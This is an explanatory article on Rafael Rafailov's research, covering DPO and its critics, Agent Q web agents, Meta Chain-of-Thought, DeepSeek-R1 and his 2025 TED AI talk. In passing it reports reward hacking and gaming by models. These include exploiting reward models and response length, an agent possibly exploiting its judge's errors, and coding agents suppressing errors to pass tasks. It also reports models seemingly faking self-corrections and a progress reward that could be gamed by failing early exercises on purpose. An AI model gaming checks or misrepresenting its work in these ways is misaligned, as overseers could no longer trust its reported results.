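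*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the method is at fault as well as the data, because DPO's optimization is itself sensitive to length. It reports that a modified version cuts output by 10% to 40% while improving performance. Both fixes keep the simple offline training that made DPO attractive. But a model can exploit more than length. When Rafailov's team added Park's penalty in the overoptimization experiments, quality still rose and then fell, and with small KL budgets the penalized model did worse than the standard one.

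### DPO as learning token by token

DPO receives one judgment per pair of answers, so it is not obvious that it can learn which words made an answer good or bad. In *From r to Q∗*, Rafailov and colleagues showed that in theory it can. For each token $a$ that follows a text $s$, they derived

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

where $r$ is the token's own reward, $V^*$ is the value of the text so far (roughly, the reward still to come) and $s'$ is the text with the token added. If a wrong word has no reward of its own but lowers the value from 2.0 to 1.2, its log-ratio times $\beta$ is −0.8. Over a whole answer the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. That last term cancels within each pair, as $Z(x)$ did in the original derivation.

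For a qualitative test, the team took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The trained model gave low rewards to the altered words and left the rewards for most other words about the same. This is encouraging, but the evidence consists of a few hand-picked examples.

They also used beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step and continues the most probable ones. The win rate was 10–15% higher with five beams than with one, but with more beams it fell and the answers became extremely long. They argue that searching for probable text under a DPO model amounts to searching for high reward, so a model can overoptimize even after training has finished.

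The token-level view suggests a second cause of overoptimization during training. The value of a text depends on the estimates for every possible next token, including those that never followed it in the data. When $\beta$ is small, this value is close to the highest of these estimates. Rafailov and colleagues pointed out that offline RL has the same problem with actions missing from its data.

The same theory helped explain why the probability of *preferred* answers often falls during DPO training. The log-ratio, averaged over answers drawn from the reference model, equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so those answers should, on average, become less probable as the trained model moves away from it. This seems harmless at first, since win rates in the overoptimization experiments initially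 improved as these probabilities fell.

### When fresh samples help

In another paper that Rafailov co-wrote, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) qualified this account. They noted that a real reference model may not match the preferred answers exactly. In their experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model lowered the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers, while Mistral 7B, trained on UltraFeedback, raised the probability of the preferred ones. They attributed the difference partly to model size and partly to UltraFeedback's pairs, which often compare a strong model's answer with a weaker model's.

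They mainly asked when training needs on-policy data, meaning answers from the current version of the model. They built tests in which the true reward depended only on the answer's length. When the best answers were very short, and therefore improbable under the reference model, frequent fresh sampling gave faster and better learning. Frequent sampling made little difference when the best answers were of average length for the dataset. Fresh samples also helped in experiments with more realistic preference data.

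This is a little surprising, because a reward model trained on the original pairs scored the fresh answers, with no new human judgments. Tajwar and colleagues classed this as offline model-based RL, the same family as LOMPO and COMBO, with a learned reward model but no need for a learned simulator.

They then combined the two approaches. For each prompt, the current model wrote several answers, a reward model ranked them, and the model trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. This method beat both offline DPO and PPO in the length tests where the best answers were improbable, though the team did not claim that it would always beat PPO. It kept DPO's loss but brought back the reward model and the text generation that DPO had removed.

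### DPO against PPO

The same month, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) published the most direct challenge from outside, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* ChatGPT and Claude used PPO, while many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues argued that the academic comparisons had used poorly tuned PPO.

They also proved that any policy PPO can reach by fully optimizing a learned reward also minimizes DPO's loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimize DPO's loss. In their example, the reference model chooses between two answers and never gives a third, and the data contain one preference, for the first over the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, even if the third has 90%. PPO's KL penalty rules out any policy that gives the third answer. The example is artificial, since a language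 model gives every answer some probability and DPO's original proof assumes this. But in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO did raise the probability of an answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. Rafailov's team reached much the same diagnosis two months later.

Xu and colleagues' larger experiments are harder to dismiss. The safety tests in the table used Llama 2 7B and measured helpfulness relative to an existing safety-trained model. The programming tests used Code Llama 34B, which could make 1,000 attempts at each problem and submit ten.

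| Method | Safe answers | Relative helpfulness | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1% | −2.12 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.0% |
| DPO repeated on fresh answers | 99.9% | −2.96 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 22.4% |

DPO's safety result depended on extra fine-tuning and careful filtering of the preference pairs, and was 55.4% without them. The programming result is the most damaging, because the model produced meaningless code after one epoch. Fresh samples did not fix this, whereas on-policy DPO beat PPO in the length tests by Tajwar and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference, since shortening an answer is much simpler than writing a correct program.

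The gap was smaller on ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. But with a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning on another set of programming problems, scoring 29.4% against 30.0% on the easiest level.

The paper also contains good evidence in DPO's favor. On that level, the initial PPO setup reduced Code Llama 34B's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. The team needed normalized reward signals, much larger batches and a slowly updated reference model to raise it to 44.4%. A group without that experience could easily have made its model worse. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* attributes DPO's adoption partly to the difficulty of optimizing with online RL. That difficulty is a reason to prefer DPO even if a well-tuned PPO would perform better.

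### Gopalan's objection

Better data coverage should reduce the problem that Rafailov's team described, but Aditya Gopalan, of the Indian Institute of Science, has argued that DPO can fail even with unlimited, noise-free preferences. DPO's derivation assumes that a policy can adjust the probability of each answer independently. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so changing one probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) showed that DPO then finds the closest reward function the model can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

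Their example has three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model with one adjustable number, $\theta$. The model gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. $\theta$ starts at zero, so all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Suppose nearly all the data compare the first answer with the third. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$ to make it more likely, which necessarily makes the second answer, the best one, less likely. At $\theta$ = 0.5, the best answer has a probability of 19% and the average reward is 0.88. If most of the data had compared the first answer with the second, $\theta$ would have moved the other way, and at −0.5 the average reward would be 1.20.

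Every preference in this example is correct, and only the mix of comparisons determines whether the model improves. RLHF with an accurate reward model would not make this mistake, because it maximizes the average reward directly. In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) said that there is in general no way to predict whether the outcome will be good or bad. The theory applies most exactly when $\beta$ is large and the model stays near its reference, and a one-parameter model is much cruder than a language model. It is unclear how often real models reverse preferences for this reason.

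Gopalan and colleagues called DPO a landmark and acknowledged the drawbacks of the RL stage, and they proposed modifying DPO rather than returning to PPO. Their method, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the data an adjustable offset so that the loss can account for rewards the model can't express, and it constrains the offsets so that they don't distort the policy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The base model scored 25.4%, DPO 27.1% and AuxDPO 39.3%. They did not compare AuxDPO with PPO on these language tasks, so its advantage over DPO is better established than its equivalence to RLHF in practice.

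### DPO in 2025 and 2026

DPO remained in wide use after these criticisms. In April 2025, Gopalan described it as widely used for aligning language models, and in a paper that October his team credited it with making fast alignment possible for companies and open-source developers. Lambert still devotes a full lecture of his current course to it and shows a DPO run on Olmo, his institute's open model, in which the probability of the preferred answers drifts down while the margin widens.

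DPO's role has become narrower, though. Lambert describes modern post-training as many rounds of feedback and optimization, with DPO as one of several interchangeable optimizers. He compares the excitement around DPO in 2024 with that around RL methods in 2025 and tool use in 2026. The comparison is his judgment of where researchers' attention went, not a measure of how many models were trained with each method.

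Lambert also points to a technical difference that favours online RL. The dataset and $\beta$ determine the single solution that DPO moves toward, while online RL trains on newly sampled answers at each step and can adjust the KL penalty along the way. The extra compute is easiest to justify in areas like programming, where tests can score each attempt without a learned reward model. No such test exists for preferences about tone or helpfulness, and DPO still needs little compute to train on pairs that a developer has already collected.

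## Agents, reasoning and industry: the case for systems that keep learning

In 2024 Rafailov moved from training models on answers people prefer to training them on tasks they can complete or fail. A web agent, a language model that operates a browser, can produce its own preference data. If one attempt to book a restaurant succeeds and another fails, no one has to judge which was better. He first added a search procedure outside the model, then argued for training the model to search by itself. By late 2025 he was arguing that models must learn how to learn.

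### Agent Q: preference pairs from a search

In *Agent Q* (2024), Putta, Mills and colleagues trained language models to shop and book restaurant tables. Rafailov is the last of the paper's seven authors, five of whom worked at the company MultiOn.

The team began without search in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a particular product. The starting model succeeded in 28.6% of the held-out tasks. Fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts raised this to 31.3%, and DPO, with successful attempts preferred to failed ones, raised it to 40.6% (a chart caption in the same paper gives 37.5%). The human average was 50.0%. Rewarding the outcome had not taught the agent to explore, as it nearly always picked something from the first page of results and ignored the next-page button.

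Agent Q adds Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing systems such as AlphaGo. Each node of the tree is a web page together with the agent's history, and each branch is an action. The search repeats these steps:

1. The model proposes several actions for the current page, such as clicking a date or typing a name.
2. A critic, which is a frozen copy of the base model, ranks the proposals. It picks the most useful one, removes it from the list and picks again until it has ranked them all.
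3. The search takes the action with the highest value of $Q+c\sqrt{\log N/(1+n)}$. Here $Q$ is the action's average success so far, $N$ counts visits to the current page, $n$ counts visits to the page the action leads to, and $c$ sets how much to explore. The second term is largest for actions the search has rarely tried.
4. The model continues from the new page until the task ends, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
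5. The search updates the average for every action along the path. If an action has succeeded in two of four tries, a fifth try that succeeds raises its $Q$ from 0.5 to 0.6.

Each action's score is then a weighted average of its success in the search and its rank from the critic. Two actions on the same page with clearly different scores become a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. These pairs show which click was better, whereas comparing two whole attempts doesn't show where the failed one went wrong.

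Putta and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect this to work. If the pairs reflect each action's true long-run value, the policy that minimizes DPO's loss has the same form as in the original derivation, with an action's value replacing an answer's reward. In practice, the search and the critic only estimate that value.

The main test used OpenTable, a live restaurant booking site, and Llama 3 70B.

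| Training | Success without search | Success with search at run time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| The same, then DPO on whole attempts | 71.8% | – |
| The same, then DPO on search pairs without the critic | 75.2% | – |
| The same, then full Agent Q | 81.7% | 95.4% |

Putta and colleagues emphasized the increase from 18.6% to 81.7% after one day of data collection. But the simplest step, imitating 600 successful attempts, accounted for 48.6 of those 63.1 points and was enough to beat an untrained GPT-4o (62.6%). The search pairs and the critic added the other 14.5. Searching at run time improved the fine-tuned model slightly more than Agent Q's extra training did.

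On WebShop, training on the new pairs scored only 0.9 points higher than DPO on whole attempts, while run-time search raised the starting model to 48.4% and Agent Q to 50.5%, just above the human average. The team thinks the new pairs added little because WebShop tasks are short, averaging 6.8 steps compared with 13.9 for a booking, so the model can learn which steps mattered from the outcome alone.

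The booking figures come from one website, and GPT-4 with vision judged whether each attempt succeeded. The same judge supplied the training rewards, so the agent may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, as a language model can exploit errors in a reward model.

Searching also takes a lot of computation. *ExACT* (2024), which used a similar tree search for web agents, reports nearly ten times the token use of an agent without one. On a live site, searching can also be dangerous, because an agent can't take back a payment or an email. Putta and colleagues acknowledged this, and said a promising next step was to train models to search for themselves.

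### Meta Chain-of-Thought: learning the search behind a solution

Language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argued that these steps are the wrong thing to learn from when a problem is very hard, because written solutions leave out the search that produced them. Rafailov is one of fourteen authors, listed in random order, so it is unclear from the paper how much of the argument is his.

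Their example is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that rotates around one point of a set until it hits another, which then becomes the pivot. The question is whether some starting line will use every point as a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. It begins by choosing a line that splits the points roughly in half, and the reason only becomes clear later. Training on the solution gives a model the right first step but none of the failed approaches that might lead someone to it.

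Xiang and colleagues described the real process as

$$q\to z_1\to\dots\to z_K\to(s_1,\dots,s_n,a)$$

where $q$ is the question, $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the steps of the written solution and $a$ is the answer. The $z$ terms are the thoughts that came first, including dead ends and checks. Ordinary chain-of-thought training covers only the part in brackets. The proposal, Meta Chain-of-Thought, is to train on the $z$ terms as well.

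The behaviour of OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model at the time, fits this account. Its output was about as long as a human solution on easy competition problems but far longer on hard ones, where its lead over most older models was also larger.

The team's own experiments were small. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics until it answered about 40% of test problems correctly at the first attempt. With 64 attempts per problem, it got at least one right for close to 85% of problems. So the model could often produce a correct solution that it could not reliably pick out, which leaves room for search and checking to help.

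In another experiment they trained a model to write up to eight solutions in a row and stop when it was confident. The model learned to make more attempts at harder problems, averaging 2.45 solutions on the easiest and 5.84 on the hardest, but accuracy rose by only 2%.

They also tried to get the behaviour by prompting. When they told Llama 3.1 70B to think aloud and verify its work, about a quarter of its solutions mentioned an error or doubt, compared with under 0.5% for an ordinary prompt. The prompt didn't consistently improve accuracy, and answers that followed a self-correction were more likely to be wrong. Xiang and colleagues suspected that models were imitating the style of careful reasoning and perhaps faking mistakes.

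They did not test the full training method, which has two stages. Developers would first run a search like Agent Q's, write out every step as text, including the backtracking, and fine-tune a model on that text. One such search, for a single problem, used up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100. In the second stage, RL would improve the model's searching by rewarding the final solution.

The second stage borrows from meta-learning, the subject Rafailov had worked on early in his PhD. Suppose a model makes $K$ attempts at a question, $S^1$ to $S^K$. Rewarding every attempt can push it to repeat its safest guess. The alternative is to maximize

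$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(S^K,q)\big]$$

the expected reward of the last attempt alone. The model can then use its earlier attempts to explore without losing anything if they fail.

Both stages need a way to check answers, and two related projects tried to supply one. For mathematics, the team began collecting problems with answers a program can verify, and had 733,692 left after strict filtering. This work led to the dataset *Big-Math* (2025). For answers that no program can check, Mahan, Phung and colleagues trained a language model to judge two answers by reasoning about them before choosing one (*Generative Reward Models*, 2024). Rafailov was one of four equal contributors. When trained with DPO on both its good and bad reasoning, the judge agreed with the recorded preferences 73.9% of the time, about as often as a standard reward model, and it did better than the standard model on unfamiliar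 kinds of data. When trained only on reasoning that had reached the right verdict, it agreed 67.4% of the time, no better than the untrained judge.

### What DeepSeek found

Xiang and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to develop this kind of reasoning from RL alone. They argued that a first stage of fine-tuning on searches was critical, since existing models had already been trained with RL on reasoning tasks and rarely backtracked.

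The same month, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) provided strong evidence against this. The Chinese company took a model that had only learned to predict text and applied RL without fine-tuning it first. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a simple program rewarded correct results and the right format. Over training, its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although no one had shown it examples of either.

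DeepSeek did use thousands of worked examples for R1, the version it released, but mainly because the first model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because large-scale RL tended to exploit them, which counts against using learned scores for intermediate steps.

The result supports the broader argument of the Meta Chain-of-Thought paper, since DeepSeek's model became much better by learning to explore before it answered. But the first stage the paper proposed turned out to be unnecessary, at least for a large enough base model.

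### From Stanford to Thinking Machines Lab

Rafailov also had a role at Google DeepMind by May 2024. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) lists him under both Stanford and DeepMind, though the affiliation could mean an internship or a longer job. The paper's method trains on single answers with individual ratings, which are easier to collect than preference pairs.

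*Agent Q* lists only Stanford as his affiliation, so it isn't evidence that he worked for MultiOn. The generative reward model paper of October 2024 and the Meta Chain-of-Thought paper of January 2025 list his affiliations as Stanford and SynthLabs, an AI company.

By October 2025 he was a reinforcement learning researcher at Thinking Machines Lab, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had co-founded the company that February, so he must have joined between February and October. The latest confirmation of his job there is a copy of his X profile from May 2026.

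Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta in early October 2025. The company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes it as an open-weights system with 975 billion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that the company admits the model is not the best available.

### The TED AI talk

Rafailov made his case for systems that keep learning at TED AI San Francisco in October 2025. His main complaint was that models don't retain what they work out. For today's models, he said, "every day is their first day of the job". A coding agent may study a program at length, add a difficult feature, and then have to study the program again the next day.

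He blamed the way developers train them. Coding agents often wrap doubtful code in an instruction that ignores any error, which he compared to duct tape. He thinks they do this because training rewards them only for finishing the current task, so anything of more general use is wasted effort. He sees the same flaw in training on mathematics, which rewards the model for solving a hard problem and then discards whatever ideas it developed on the way.

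He proposed instead giving a model an advanced textbook to work through exercise by exercise, and rewarding its progress. Suppose one model solves 80% of the exercises in both the first and last chapters, while another improves from 30% to 70%. A reward for progress favours the second model, whereas the usual reward favours the first because it solves more exercises.

Taken literally, such a reward would let a model increase its measured progress by failing the early exercises on purpose. Rewarding only the final result, as in the Meta Chain-of-Thought proposal, would remove that incentive. VentureBeat's account of the talk doesn't give a formula, so it isn't clear how Rafailov would deal with this.

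He predicted that the first superintelligence would be a "superhuman learner", able to propose theories, test them by experiment and adapt, rather than a "god-level reasoner". He gave no date. At one point he called the answer to how to build such a system "quite prosaic", saying that the architecture is mostly in place and that the right data and objectives are missing. But he later said the work would need many breakthroughs, including in memory and optimization.

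VentureBeat presented the talk as a challenge to the whole industry and wrote that, in Rafailov's view, the leading companies "have the strategy backwards". None of its quotations from him goes that far. He said he saw no saturation, that large-scale RL was only beginning, and that it would produce capable general agents. But he objected to the idea that this would be enough. "Under our current paradigms, under any scale", he said, AI would still lack the ability to learn.

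VentureBeat does not quote Rafailov on AI risk or regulation. Of his work on agents, *Agent Q* comes closest to these topics, with a warning about letting agents act freely on payments and email.

### Would scaling be enough?

The best argument against Rafailov comes from DeepSeek's result. He and his co-authors had thought models would need special training to search and backtrack, but a plain reward for correct answers produced both. Learning on the job could emerge the same way. An agent that works on one program for weeks can't succeed without learning how the program works, so training on longer tasks might produce this ability without any new objective.

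Rafailov's plan is similar. He believes that "general purpose learning algorithms can emerge from large scale training" if the tasks can't be solved without learning. The disagreement is mostly about whether ordinary tasks, made longer and harder, would meet that condition. If they would, what he thinks is missing from "current paradigms" is already there.

A second reply is that a model may not need to change its weights to remember. An agent can keep notes and read them the next day, and Inkling can take in up to a million tokens at once. This weakens the complaint about the first day of the job. But the model has to reread its notes each time, and reading about a skill is often less useful than having it. Xiang and colleagues also pointed out that the length of text a model can handle limits how much searching it can do within that text. That length also limits how much the model can remember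 from notes.

A more practical objection is that even if Rafailov is right that current methods can't produce a superhuman learner, they might produce systems good enough at AI research to help find methods that can. In that case, the missing ability would be much less of a barrier.

His forecast about agents is easier to check. He said that within a year or two, people would look back on the coding agents of 2025 the way they now look back on translation and summarization models from several years ago. Thirteen months later, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reported that a model small enough to run on a laptop had resolved 48.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. One score can't measure everything that has changed since 2025, but coding agents have improved quickly and the forecast looks sound so far.

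This success doesn't settle the larger question, because Rafailov and his opponents both predict that agents will keep getting better at separate tasks with scale. A more useful test would give an agent the same job for several months, without its developers retraining it, and measure whether it gets faster and makes fewer mistakes. If agents trained in the current way passed, his claim that no amount of scale is enough would be wrong.
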